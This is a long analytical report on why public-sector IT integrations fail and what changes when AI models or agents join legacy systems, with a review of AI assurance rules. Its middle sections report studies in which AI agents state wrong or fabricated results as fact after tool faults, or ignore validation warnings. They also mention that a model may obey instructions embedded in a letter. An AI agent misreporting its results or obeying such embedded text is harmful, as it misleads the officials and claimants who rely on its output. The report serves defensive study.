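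Britain has a similar problem with its plan to move departments' finance, personnel and payroll work onto five groups of shared platforms by 2028. According to *NAO warns shared services strategy may fall short of promised benefits* (Horton, 2026), the National Audit Office found in March 2026 that no single owner in central government had a clear mandate to make departments take part or to settle problems that cross departments. At least 25 other digital programmes will eventually have to connect to these platforms. The government has already abandoned one, a recruitment system for the civil service, because it could not connect.

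In December 2025, the Public Accounts Committee called for each British public service to have a "single service owner", a senior official who answers for the service from start to finish. Without one, it found, departments concentrate on the separate components rather than how they fit together. The committee was examining cost and productivity, and its finding does not mention errors. It seems reasonable to extend the finding to errors, because an official who cannot see what a service costs from end to end is unlikely to see where records go missing.

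Having an owner doesn't guarantee that a system will work, though. The three executives in charge of Phoenix used their authority to cut functions and cancel the pilot. A missing owner is also not enough to cause a failure. The committee asked departments to appoint owners for all the identified services that still lack one, and most of those services presumably work on an ordinary day.

These reports offer less support for mismatched meaning and silent loss. Michigan's reviewers and VA's inspectors found these failures by following individual cases, whereas GAO and the committee mostly compared how organisations manage their work. Complaints about data are common but often too general to show which kind of failure occurred. The National Audit Office warned in June 2026 that poor-quality data was holding back financial management, according to Public Finance's *Legacy systems and data issues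 undermining financial management* (2026). "Poor quality" could mean that a figure is wrong, or that a correct figure means something else in the receiving system.

### Two audits from late 2026

Vermont is replacing five systems, including its personnel and accounting software, with a commercial product called Workday. In November 2026 auditors called the state's progress "unsatisfactory" and wrote that questions about how Workday would replace and interact with the old software "remain unanswered" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Vermont’s $80M IT overhaul pause lengthens as ‘shocking’ audit finds more concerns*). The project had effectively been paused since April, and the state has set aside six more months to prepare.

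The legislature's IT consultant had been giving similar warnings for two years. Gauvin (2024) found that the state had skipped the usual comparison between the functions it needed and those Workday offered. Gauvin (2025) told legislators that no contract required anyone to search the old systems for necessary functions that did not match Workday's. The project would confirm any gaps during a design phase that continued into testing, which might leave too little time to close them.

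By April 2026, one contractor was installing Workday on the assumption that the state's requirements were known and stable, while another was still working out what they were. Neither contract covered closing the resulting gaps, according to *ERP Project Update* (Gauvin, 2026). The state had also not assessed whether it would have to change the hundreds of systems connected to its old accounting software.

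State officials dispute part of this account. VTDigger (2025) quoted one as saying that the state had done "multiple gap analyses". Three days after the consultant's April presentation, the transportation agency told legislators in *Enterprise Resource Planning (ERP) Project Testimony Response* (Morse, 2026) that it had completed the analysis for its accounting and timesheet systems. Both accounts could be true, since one agency can know its own gaps while nobody has a plan for the whole project.

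When Vermont officials found more connections between personnel and finance than they had expected, they combined the two launches and postponed them, whereas Canada's payroll executives went ahead with theirs. Vermont already uses Workday's budget module, but its personnel and accounting work has not moved to Workday. The audit is therefore evidence that the conditions for a failure persist, but it is too early to say whether one will follow.

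In October 2024, Canada's border agency launched a C$800 million system for collecting duties on commercial imports. Two years later, the auditor general reported that the system is good at its main job, processing import declarations, but that staff had developed at least 38 manual workarounds to make it function properly (Smith, 2026, *Canada’s new $800M customs tool is so glitchy that agents are using*). Some of the workarounds use the old systems that the new one was meant to replace, so the agency has had to delay retiring those systems.

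The agency expects the workarounds to take at least 92,000 hours of staff time a year (The Canadian Press, *The auditor general just released nine reports*, 2026), roughly the work of 50 full-time employees. Staff now make by hand the corrections that the software doesn't make. Anyone who replaces this system, or adds an AI tool to it, will first have to find out about those 38 workarounds.

### What audits cannot establish

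Auditors often examine projects that are already in trouble. When GAO chose past reports for the 2025 review, it gave priority to those that covered several agencies, had important recommendations outstanding or had drawn attention from Congress. These criteria are sensible for identifying urgent problems, but the resulting selection is weak evidence of how often projects go wrong.

Auditing only failed projects also makes causes hard to identify. In an invented set of 100 projects, 20 fail, and 16 of those 20 had cut their testing to meet a deadline. Whether this is evidence against cutting tests depends on how many of the 80 successful projects did the same. If 64 of them did, the failure rate is 20% with or without the cuts. If only 16 did, the failure rate is 50% among projects that cut testing and 6% among those that did not. An audit of failures provides the 16 out of 20 but not the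 figure for successful projects.

Audits include some successes. On the day it criticised the customs system, Canada's audit office praised a programme that monitors pesticides in water. But samples of IT projects tend to be small. VTDigger (2023) reported that only one of six projects in a Vermont audit had finished on time and within budget. Six projects are too few to give a reliable rate, and a system delivered late may still pay people correctly.

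VA's record system is a test of the auditors' advice because the department has not followed much of it. In November 2026 GAO reported that VA had not fully carried out 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations and still lacked a complete schedule. But the 2026 rollout went much faster than the rollout to the first six sites, which took more than three years, and VA says the early results from Michigan are mostly good. VA standardised its procedures before the faster rollout, which may have made up for the incomplete schedule. It may also be too early for problems to have appeared.

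Hindsight also makes the evidence harder to judge. The 18 documented warnings about HealthCare.gov look damning now, but successful projects receive warnings too, and people have less reason to go back and count them. Evidence from before the outcome is more convincing, such as what Vermont's consultant wrote before the main launches and the advice Gartner gave Canada weeks before Phoenix went live.

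What auditors find also depends on what they are allowed to examine. Vermont's state auditor, Hoffer, explains in *Common audit findings* that the office generally does not question the legislature's choices and deals mainly with how departments carry them out. Auditors with that remit might criticise the testing of a benefit system without asking whether the law had made the benefit too complicated to administer. VA's inspectors looked for harm to patients, the aviation panel for the cause of an outage, and MPs for waste. A pattern may be missing from one of their reports because nobody was assigned to look for it.

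Few auditors trace a fault to the code, but the NATS panel did, with the manufacturer's help. Auditors in Washington State have also examined the programming of the government system that calculates school funding. Its core is 17 years old and relies on eight feeder systems, according to Shoreline Area News (2026). In other cases the technical evidence is thinner. Much of the public description of Michigan's averaging formula comes from a lawsuit. Canadian officials had barely begun to analyse Phoenix's custom programs when the first audit took place, so readers of the audits cannot tell which errors came from faulty software and which came from losing experienced staff.

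Auditors also depend on what agencies record. One major IRS project was within its schedule estimates for 2019 and 2020, but the agency had changed the plan several times and a milestone had slipped from 2014 to 2023. The agency's quarterly reports to Congress and the public left out the earlier goals, so readers could not see the delay.

### Which patterns should carry over to AI

AI did not cause any of the eight service failures in the table, so any lesson for AI depends on whether the same mechanism would still cause failures in a system that includes an AI model.

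Failures caused by mismatched meaning between systems would persist even with a very capable model. Such a model could not recover fortnightly earnings from the annual totals behind Robodebt, and the old system it connects to would have the same limits as before.

Silent loss should also occur with AI systems, for a similar reason. The unknown queue in Spokane would have collected an order drafted by a model too, and reconciliation would reveal the missing order in the same way.

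Organisations cut testing short to meet launch dates and leave no one in charge because of how they manage projects. Adding AI does not change that, so both problems are likely to persist. But the audits provide only modest evidence of how much either problem contributes to failures in ordinary software, and they cannot provide better evidence for AI.

It is plausible but unproven that more errors get through when clerks no longer correct them informally. The payslip example showed this risk when a model takes over typing from clerks. A fixed program passes on an odd figure without flagging it, but a language model might flag it, as a good clerk would, if its instructions allow this and someone reads the message. It might also change a figure that was right. The audits contain no measurements of either effect.

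The least certain pattern is a single fault stopping a whole service. NATS's designers chose to have the system shut down rather than use doubtful data, but a language model will usually return some answer even when its input makes no sense, so a bad record may produce a wrong label without stopping the service. The person given that label might be the only one able to notice the error. A shared component can still stop a whole service, as HealthCare.gov's login system did, and a department that uses one model for several services would face the same risk.

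## What changes when one of the connected parts is an AI model?

An AI model usually returns an answer even when its input is incomplete or wrong. A risk model with half its inputs missing still produces a score, and a language model given the wrong page can still write a fluent summary. The next system gets an answer in the expected format and no error message. If the model is an agent, it may also change a record or issue a payment.

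Fixed programs can hide errors in the same way, as Robodebt's averaging did. But a programmer can learn what a fixed program does with a blank field by reading its code, whereas finding out how an AI model handles one requires testing.

### Hospital risk models after a change of record system

Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, replaced its intensive care record system in 2008. The new system used different codes for the same measurements. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

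In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) used the hospital's past records to find out how this change would have affected predictive models. Using 21,877 intensive care stays, they trained models to predict from the first 24 hours of data whether the patient would die in intensive care. The inputs included 181 laboratory results and vital signs, each identified by its code. For each year from 2003, they trained the models on all earlier years and tested them on that year, as a hospital that retrained its model annually would.

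They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC between the first test year and any later year.

| Type of model | Largest fall with the original codes | Largest fall with regrouped codes |
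|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network that allows for missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The models kept producing predictions because empty inputs were normal. Doctors order only the tests a patient needs, so more than 90% of the dataset's hourly values were missing, and the researchers' software filled the gaps by a standard method. Once heart rates arrived under a new code, the old heart rate input looked the same as if nobody had taken the patient's pulse.

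Most of the models did not recover quickly even after retraining on data that included records from the new system, though GRU-D began to improve after about two years. Grouping the codes by hand worked better. The researchers used clinical knowledge to sort the 181 codes into 68 categories with common units, so that items 211 and 220045 both fed a single heart rate input. An automatic method that matched the codes' written descriptions to a medical dictionary helped some models but not the random forest or the LSTM. The manual grouping serves as an interface contract, but it applies only to this hospital's data, so another hospital would need to write its own.

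The usual way of testing such models would have hidden the problem. The public version of the dataset disguises the dates to protect privacy, so other researchers had mixed all the years together before dividing the records into training and test sets. When Nestor and colleagues did the same, the random forest scored 0.82 with the original codes, but it averaged 0.76 when tested only on years that were not in its training data. With regrouped codes, the corresponding scores were 0.86 and 0.85.

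No patient's care depended on these models, but mistakes in mapping codes have affected real patients. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) cites mapping errors that affected 270,000 people and involved QRisk2, a statistical formula that British doctors used to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease.

### Unchanged models with changing inputs

A model can also lose accuracy even when the system stays the same. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in everyday clinical use for 18 to 24 months. Nobody altered the models during that time, and all four had passed their tests before launch.

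One model predicted whether a ward patient would need intensive care within 24 hours. Its AUROC was 0.82 in testing and 0.81 in the first six months of use, so it still ranked patients about as well as before. But its calibration, meaning how well predicted risks match actual outcomes, had already worsened. The calibration slope is 1 when the spread of predictions is right, and lower when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. It fell from 1.01 in testing to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that. If a hospital acts when a patient's risk passes a fixed threshold, the wrong number of patients will pass it.

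The decline was associated with missing or late inputs, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and much more weakly with changes in patients' age, sex and other characteristics. The study is observational, so something else may have caused both the missing data and the worse predictions. Missing inputs are still a useful warning because staff can count them as soon as the model runs, but checking whether a prediction was right took from one day to eight weeks, depending on the system.

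Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, caught a problem by monitoring inputs in this way. It used a model with 48 inputs to choose patients with chronic illnesses for follow-up by nurses. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), the monitoring system detected a shift in the values of one blood test in mid-2023. Investigators traced the shift to a new testing kit that laboratories had adopted that March. The kit had slightly changed what the values meant, although the field kept the same name.

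A model's performance can decline without a faulty connection. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a score that the US veterans' health service calculates for more than five million people. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores in 2016, 18.3% went into hospital or died within 90 days. By 2020 that rate had fallen to 14.3%, mainly during the pandemic, while the rate among all veterans had fallen from 3.8% to 3.0%. Both rates fell by about a fifth, so the score probably ranked people almost as well as before, but a smaller share of those it flagged were about to become seriously ill.

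### A false diagnosis in a London patient's record

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes, although he did not have the disease. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reconstructed what happened from the man's medical records and statements by the National Health Service (NHS).

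The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. His family doctor's records from around that time contained a summary labelled "generated by Annie AI", which did not mention tonsillitis. According to the summary, he had chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from heart disease. It also listed type 2 diabetes, several medicines with their doses, and a hospital address of 456 Care Road, "Health City".

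Annie, a product of Anima Health, reads documents that arrive at a doctor's practice and suggests a summary and medical codes, which a member of staff has to review before filing. Dr Matthew Noble, speaking for the NHS, said the reviewer had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but was distracted and accidentally saved the original version. Noble called this a "one-off case of human error".

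Once the summary was in the record, the false diagnosis looked like any other. It presumably led to the screening invitation, although Nolan could not confirm the link. The man happened to have a routine blood test the day after he opened the letter, and the nurse questioned the diagnosis. Together they found the AI summary in his notes.

Noble explained the final step but not why the summary was wrong. An NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" if a tool produces completely inaccurate summaries. The software also accepted the uncorrected text just as it would have accepted the reviewer's version. Automatically checking the hospital's name against a list of real hospitals could have stopped this entry. Comparing the medicines in the summary with the practice's own prescriptions would catch a wider range of errors, including false summaries that name a real hospital.

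The same kind of record could soon pass through two language models. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London has used a model since August 2025 to help write discharge letters, which summarise a patient's hospital stay, and the NHS plans to offer the tool nationally. Doctors' groups have asked for more evidence that it is safe, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool*. When a family doctor's practice receives one of these letters, a reviewer there can check an AI summary against the letter. The reviewer usually can't check the letter against what happened in hospital, so they would approve an accurate summary of a wrong letter.

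### Defects where language models meet other software

Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, looked for integration defects in 100 open-source applications that used language models. They counted a failure as an integration failure only if developers could reduce it by changing how the parts interact, without changing the model itself. They reviewed more than 3,000 problem reports from users and developers, then checked every application for the same kinds of fault. They found 546 defects of 18 types, and 77 applications had more than three types.

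In 85 applications, the software could send the model more text than the model could process at once. In 83, the developers had not checked the format of the model's input, and in 26 the model could return output in a format that the rest of the program did not expect. For instance, an old benefit system that needs a date as eight digits may reject "3 March" or store part of it as something else.

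These rates are probably out of date. Models now accept much longer texts and follow formatting instructions more reliably than in 2024, and around 40% of the applications were less than a year old. But a better model does not make up for a missing input check, because it still receives whatever the program sends.

More recent studies look at the connections between models and other software. *LIDL* (2026) sorts 146 defects into four groups, one of which covers problems with external tools, such as requests with the wrong parameters and tools that fail to run. Many developers now make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to databases and other programs. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) identifies five broad categories of fault, and practitioners confirmed that all the faults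 specific to MCP occur in practice. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) draws on 833 confirmed faults from 473 projects. The 55 developers it surveyed had met, on average, 20 of its 27 fault types. The two MCP studies show how varied the faults are, but not how often connections fail.

These connections can also make a model more accurate. Britain's Government Digital Service and the National Archives used MCP to give AI models access to legislation and court judgments, and invited about 40 lawyers, engineers and others to try it. *GDS and National Archives pilot highlights importance of data maturity* (Horton, 2026) reports that early evidence suggested much better answers than the models gave from their training data alone. The National Archives already kept its data in very good order, but many departments with old systems do not.

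When one of the connected parts is an AI model, its errors can look like normal output. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an AI agent in live use inside a health record system. Of 107 user comments, 42 reported problems with turning a consultation into structured entries in the patient's chart. One clinician praised the written history but found that the treatment plan was a single sentence. Another found that a patient had described her father's psychiatric problems and the notes recorded them as hers. The developers traced that error to vague instructions about who was speaking, and also changed their speech recognition supplier.

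*Ascent* (2026) describes an agent that writes database queries for medical researchers, who made 13,002 calls to it between July and September. Some queries returned the wrong patients. For example, an automatically expanded list of diagnosis codes could cover more conditions than the researcher intended. In other cases, a count of zero or a nearly perfect match revealed that the query had used the wrong table or unit. The database reported no errors in these cases, so finding the mistakes depended on someone who knew roughly what the answer should be.

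### Agents that accept incomplete answers

An agent depends on what other software returns to it, so researchers have tested agents by deliberately breaking that software. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and introduced nine kinds of fault. They compared the final answers from 2,100 runs with the correct ones. The table shows four of the faults.

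| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete but plausible data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Corrupted data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| No reply in time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Access refused | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one task, a file read returned only half the rows. The agent added them up and reported $32,000 as the total "across all rows", when the correct total was $48,750. The spreadsheet process that dropped COVID-19 cases in England also produced a file that looked complete.

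The better agents made fewer of these errors but still made some. DeepSeek-V4 gave a confident wrong answer in 5.5% of all runs, compared with 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. In runs with incomplete data, DeepSeek-V4's rate was 27.2%. When Kaynar and colleagues added a stronger model to supervise the agents and ordinary code to recheck totals and figures, confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% across all four agents.

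An agent can also look for the right data, make a mistake in its request, and receive a wrong answer that is reported as a success. Programs query each other through an application programming interface (API), which returns a status code with each reply. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested the APIs of 15 public research databases. Eleven returned a success code with a wrong or incomplete result for at least one kind of plausible mistake in a request. Many ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record, which produced totals up to 691 times too large.

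The researchers then built a catalogue with the same kind of fault and asked agents to count the records that met two or three conditions. Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulty runs. Three versions of OpenAI's more advanced GPT-5.6 did only slightly better, with wrong counts in 70.2%. Nothing in the reply shows that the database ignored a condition, because a wrong count looks like any other number.

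Asking the database two more questions can reveal the fault. Let N(A) be the number of records that meet condition A. Every one of them either meets condition B or does not, so

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

Suppose a pension database holds records of 1,000 people over 90, of whom 60 live in Wales. It should return 60 for a count of those in Wales and 940 for a count of those elsewhere. If it ignores the region, it returns 1,000 for both, and the two counts add up to 2,000 instead of 1,000. Comparing this sum with the total reveals the error even if nobody knows how many people over 90 live in Wales.

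Telling the agents that a count had failed this check made little difference. They still gave wrong answers in 70.1% of the faulty runs, often while mentioning the warning. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the rate fell to 18.2%, but ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. The most reliable method was having the software around the agent withhold any count that failed. Wrong answers then fell to 1.7% for the open models and 0.5% for GPT-5.6.

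This method mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. Dip and colleagues calculated that if faults affected a quarter of tasks, the agents would answer 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. A public body would need staff to handle the other 33% of tasks. The check would also miss a database that had not yet loaded last night's batch file, because counts from out-of-date records still add up.

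### Repeated payments and shared accounts

Suppose an agent asks an old payment system to pay someone £200. The system makes the payment but replies too slowly, so the agent receives a timeout error. If the agent tries again, the person gets £400. Automatic retries are common in agent software. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a plugin for Google's agent toolkit retries a failed tool up to three times. If the payment system accepted every request but always replied too late, it would make four payments, totalling £800.

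Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, measured how often an AI agent repeated actions in a simulation. The agent had to activate a customer account and send one welcome message, or record an invoice. When told to retry after any error without checking, it repeated an action in 20% to 76% of runs, depending on the task and how often faults occurred. When the software around it first checked whether the action had already happened, the figure fell to between 0% and 20%. Each combination of conditions had only 25 runs. Because the agent was told to retry without checking, the percentages show the danger of that rule, not how often agents repeat actions in general.

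With blind retries, the agent still completed the invoice task in 96% to 100% of runs, because the final record was correct. A test that checked only that record would have passed an agent that wrote it twice. If an agent sends a payment or a letter twice, the duplicate causes harm even when the final record is correct.

A standard protection is the idempotency key, a unique label that stays the same on every attempt at one action. The receiving system remembers the labels and ignores any request that repeats one. If an old system's fixed record layouts have no room for the label, the software that connects it to the agent has to keep the list. Checking before retrying is also harder with old systems. If new payments appear in the record only after an overnight batch, an agent that checks in the afternoon will find nothing and pay again. It would have to wait until the next day to check.

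Access rights can make such mistakes larger. An old system may have only a few types of user account, and the simplest way to connect an agent is to give it the same access as a caseworker. A department could tolerate a caseworker's access to every record because one person can change only so many in a day, but an agent can change thousands. If the agent shares an account with staff, the system's log may not show which changes it made. Broad access is also a security risk, because a language model can treat text in a letter as an instruction, which the agent could then carry out. Giving the agent a separate account that can change only addresses, up to a daily limit, would reduce all of these risks. If the old system cannot enforce such limits, the connecting software has to.

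Undoing a mistake in an old system is often difficult because other systems have already acted on it. Suppose an agent enters a wrong address on Monday afternoon. That night the batch run copies it to another benefit's system and prints a letter with the claimant's bank details. Staff can correct the address on Tuesday, and the next run will update the other system, but the letter will still go to a stranger. A wrong payment is also hard to reverse because the department has to ask the person for the money back. For actions like these, staff have to approve the change before the agent writes to the record. Holding changes in a queue until the evening would also give staff time to cancel them.

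Existing oversight in government may not suit agents. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six German agencies, three federal, two state and one municipal. The officials said that specific events, such as starting a project or using a new kind of data, triggered approvals, and that oversight generally did not continue after a project was approved. An agent can take a different route through several departments' systems for each case without triggering any of those events. Schmitz and colleagues recommend spreading responsibility to the departments that use the agents, with central coordination. They also warn that it may not be possible to observe the whole of a process that runs partly on old systems and paper, and suggest that staff take over where automatic monitoring is not enough.

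Six interviews in one country are a small sample, and the officials had all taken the same AI course. They mostly described how their agencies oversee ordinary digital projects, so the conclusions about agents are the researchers' own.

### Translating old code with AI

Public bodies can also replace an old system by having a language model translate its code into a modern language. The translated program then has to work with every system that used the old one. Those systems may rely on details that no specification mentions, like the undeclared consumers that Google's engineers described.

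Rounding is one such detail. In COBOL, a calculation drops any digits that do not fit the field unless the programmer asks for rounding. An annual award of £5,010 divided by 52 is £96.346, which the old program would store as £96.34. A translation that rounds to the nearest penny would store £96.35. The new figure is arguably better, but an accounting system that repeats the old calculation and requires an exact match would reject the payment. Across 100,000 varied awards, about half would differ by a penny. That adds up to only about £500 a week, but staff would have to deal with about 50,000 rejected payments.

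File layouts can cause similar trouble. Many old programs find a value by its position, such as a date in characters 41 to 48 of each line. If the translated program allows two more characters for surnames, the date moves, and the neighbouring program reads the wrong eight characters. The translated program could still pass every test of its calculations.

To replace the old program safely, engineers need to show that the new one is equivalent, meaning that

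new(x) = old(x) for every possible input x.

Here x includes stored records as well as incoming data, and the output includes every file sent to another system. The most direct check is to give both programs the same past cases and compare their outputs character by character. Tests that the translating model writes may repeat its misunderstandings, but comparing against the old program's real output does not depend on the model's reading of the code.

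Such a comparison covers only the cases in it. If n randomly chosen cases all match, the true share of mismatches is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Even after a million matching cases, the true rate could therefore be as high as three errors per million. When Britain's pension service paid 12.8 million people a week, that rate could have meant up to 38 wrong payments every week. This bound applies only if future cases resemble past ones. Records from one summer month would not include the yearly increase in benefit rates or 29 February.

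Engineers can instead try to prove that the two programs are equivalent. They turn both into logical formulas and use a program called a solver to search for an input that would give different outputs. The solver either finds one, which the engineers can examine, or shows that none exists. A proof covers rare cases that the tests missed, but it depends on an accurate description of both languages and of the files the programs read and write. If the description leaves out what happens when a file arrives late, the proof doesn't cover that case.

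Equivalence also preserves the old program's mistakes. If engineers correct one, they have to find out which neighbouring systems had been compensating for it.

### A planning pilot that left the old system alone

Four British local authorities have been trying a more cautious approach since autumn 2025. When someone applies for permission to build, the authority must publish the documents but protect personal information in them, such as signatures and telephone numbers, which staff used to find and remove by hand. In *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning*, Malmqvist and Barber (2026) describe a system that uses AI models to read the documents and suggest what to remove. It also suggests entries for fields such as the title and date, and checks site plans for required features such as a north arrow.

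The developers added the suggestions to the planning software that officers already used, without changing its core. Before an officer sees a suggestion, ordinary code checks that the model's output has the expected format and applies fixed rules to filter out likely errors. If the output is invalid, the system can try once more with more explicit instructions, which does no harm because the model only reads the document again. Nothing enters the record until an officer confirms it, and a permanent log keeps both the suggestions and the officer's choices.

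The available accuracy figures come from a controlled trial with 440 documents before the pilot. Officers accepted 92% of suggestions, and the median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35. The system found 96% of all personal details, with rates of 97% for names and 92% for signatures. One of the two authors works for the company that supplies the planning software.

If the system detects 96% of personal details and its misses are independent, the chance that it finds all ten details in a document is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. About one such document in three would then have at least one missed detail. An officer can easily reject a wrong suggestion, but a missed signature is not on the list of suggestions, so the officer has to read the whole document to find it. This uses up some of the time saved. The authorities are now collecting figures from live use.

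## What do current AI assurance regimes test?

*AI assurance* is the testing, documentation and review meant to justify trust in an AI system. The accuracy trial that preceded the British planning pilot is one example. The European Union, the United States and Britain have all published rules or guidance on such checks, but they differ on whether the tests should cover the AI model, the software built around it, or the whole service, including the old systems the tool feeds.

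The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers both companies and public bodies. American federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. They can also use the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Britain relies mainly on guidance. The government's AI Playbook tells departments to test products before deployment and keep checking them in use. A framework for government teams, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, gives more detail. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) adds questions for the committees that oversee risk in public bodies.

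| Regime | What someone tests | Who tests it | When | Connected systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk uses) | The AI system, for the purpose its provider states | The provider; the deployer monitors | Before release, then during use | The provider documents the links and guards against errors from other systems |
| US memorandum M-25-21 (high-impact uses) | The AI in its planned use | The agency | Before deployment, then during use | Absent from the list of minimum practices |
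| NIST framework (voluntary) | The AI system, in conditions like those of its real use | Whoever adopts the framework | At every stage | Part of the risk assessment, but each organisation picks its own tests |
| UK Playbook and testing framework (guidance) | The model and, separately, the whole system around it | The project team | At every stage | In scope, including integrations and data flows |
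| National Audit Office guide (questions) | Nothing directly | Committees question managers | During planning, pilots and expansion | In scope, including legacy systems |

### Which tools the rules cover

The AI Act's main testing duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. But the Act exempts AI that performs only a narrow procedural task. Its introductory text gives the examples of turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and detecting duplicates among large numbers of applications. Public bodies often attach such tools to old systems. The payslip reader described earlier would probably be exempt unless it profiled people, even though the figures it passes on determine how much people receive.

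The Act also leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. That exclusion would probably have covered Robodebt, Michigan's fraud software and most payment engines. The British testing framework includes rule-based systems and advises teams to verify that all the rules and conditions are correct and complete.

According to National Law Review's summary, M-25-21 treats AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Officials could also disagree about whether a payslip reader meets this definition. One might argue that the benefit rules are the basis of the award and the reader only supplies figures, while another might point out that a wrong figure leads to a wrong award.

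Each American agency makes that judgement for itself. A 2024 memorandum had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety, which M-25-21 merged. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that the newer approach makes consistent implementation harder because it leaves more to each agency. The newer approach also lets agencies try out tools quickly, which was one of the government's aims.

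A department cannot classify an AI tool it does not know it has. The National Audit Office points out that suppliers now routinely build AI into ordinary office and business software as a background function, and that users do not always notice. An update to a case system could therefore add AI to a service without anyone starting an AI project, so nobody would ask which rules apply.

### Where the test stops

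The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and to show that it performs consistently for its "intended purpose". The provider defines that purpose, which affects how much the test covers. If the payslip reader's purpose is to extract pay from payslips, a score of 99% may be enough. If its purpose is to record claimants' income, the provider also has to check how the case system handles four-weekly pay, and would find the fault.

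The Act also requires the provider's technical documentation to describe how the AI system interacts with other hardware and software. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. The resilience requirement would cover a model that receives blank fields after a hospital changes its codes. It fits the payslip case less well, because the reader sends a correct amount and the error arises later, in a system that contains no AI.

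The NIST framework groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping covers the risks of every component, including third-party software and data. Measuring includes showing that the AI system performs well in conditions similar to those where it will be used. A tester could satisfy that advice by running the payslip reader on real payslips, some of them four-weekly, without connecting it to the case system. Another tester might count the case system as one of the conditions of use. The framework allows either interpretation, and because it is voluntary, nobody has to choose the more demanding one.

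Only the British testing framework explicitly separates work on the model, which it calls "evaluation", from checks on the whole AI-enabled system, which it calls "testing". It lists infrastructure, integrations, user interfaces and data flows as parts of that system. Its quality attributes include compatibility, which teams examine by testing the tool with different databases, browsers and programming interfaces, and reliability, for which it suggests deliberately introducing faults. Kaynar and colleagues used this method to show that agents accept half-complete files.

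The framework's advice on data is narrower. It defines data correctness as the quality and diversity of the training data, and some of its sample measures would miss a misread value, such as the share of records that pass automatic validation. A four-weekly wage of £1,600 in a monthly field would pass because it is also a plausible monthly wage. Another sample measure, a list of expected situations with a count of test records for each, would work better if someone thought to include four-weekly pay.

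Departments can also adapt the framework, which is meant to set a minimum baseline for AI that affects the public but describes itself as neither a checklist nor a rigid standard. This flexibility suits tools that range from spelling assistants to medical diagnosis, but it also lets a team short of time cut back the system tests and keep the model evaluation, which is usually easier to run because it needs no access to anyone else's software.

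The National Audit Office's guide comes closest to covering the failures that auditors have recorded. It warns that AI may not work well with legacy systems and that this can cause "unexpected compatibility problems". It suggests that committees ask whether existing systems, data and business processes can cope with AI at scale, and whether managers have considered effects on work outside the pilot. It also suggests asking about the loss of institutional knowledge, which a department risks when software takes over from clerks who used to convert the occasional figure.

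The guide's most specific question about connections is whether the interfaces between legacy and modern systems are "secured", and it appears in the security section. An interface can be secure against intruders and still feed an annual pay figure into a calculation meant for fortnightly pay. Committees also depend on accurate answers, and one that asked about Phoenix before its launch might have been told that departments were ready.

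### Before launch and after it

The AI Act puts most of the work on the provider before release. For benefit systems, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body. The deployer must then follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This is close to a duty to check the input side of the connection, since a department is often the only party that knows where an input came from. The Act sets no matching duty for the point where the tool's output enters the old system.

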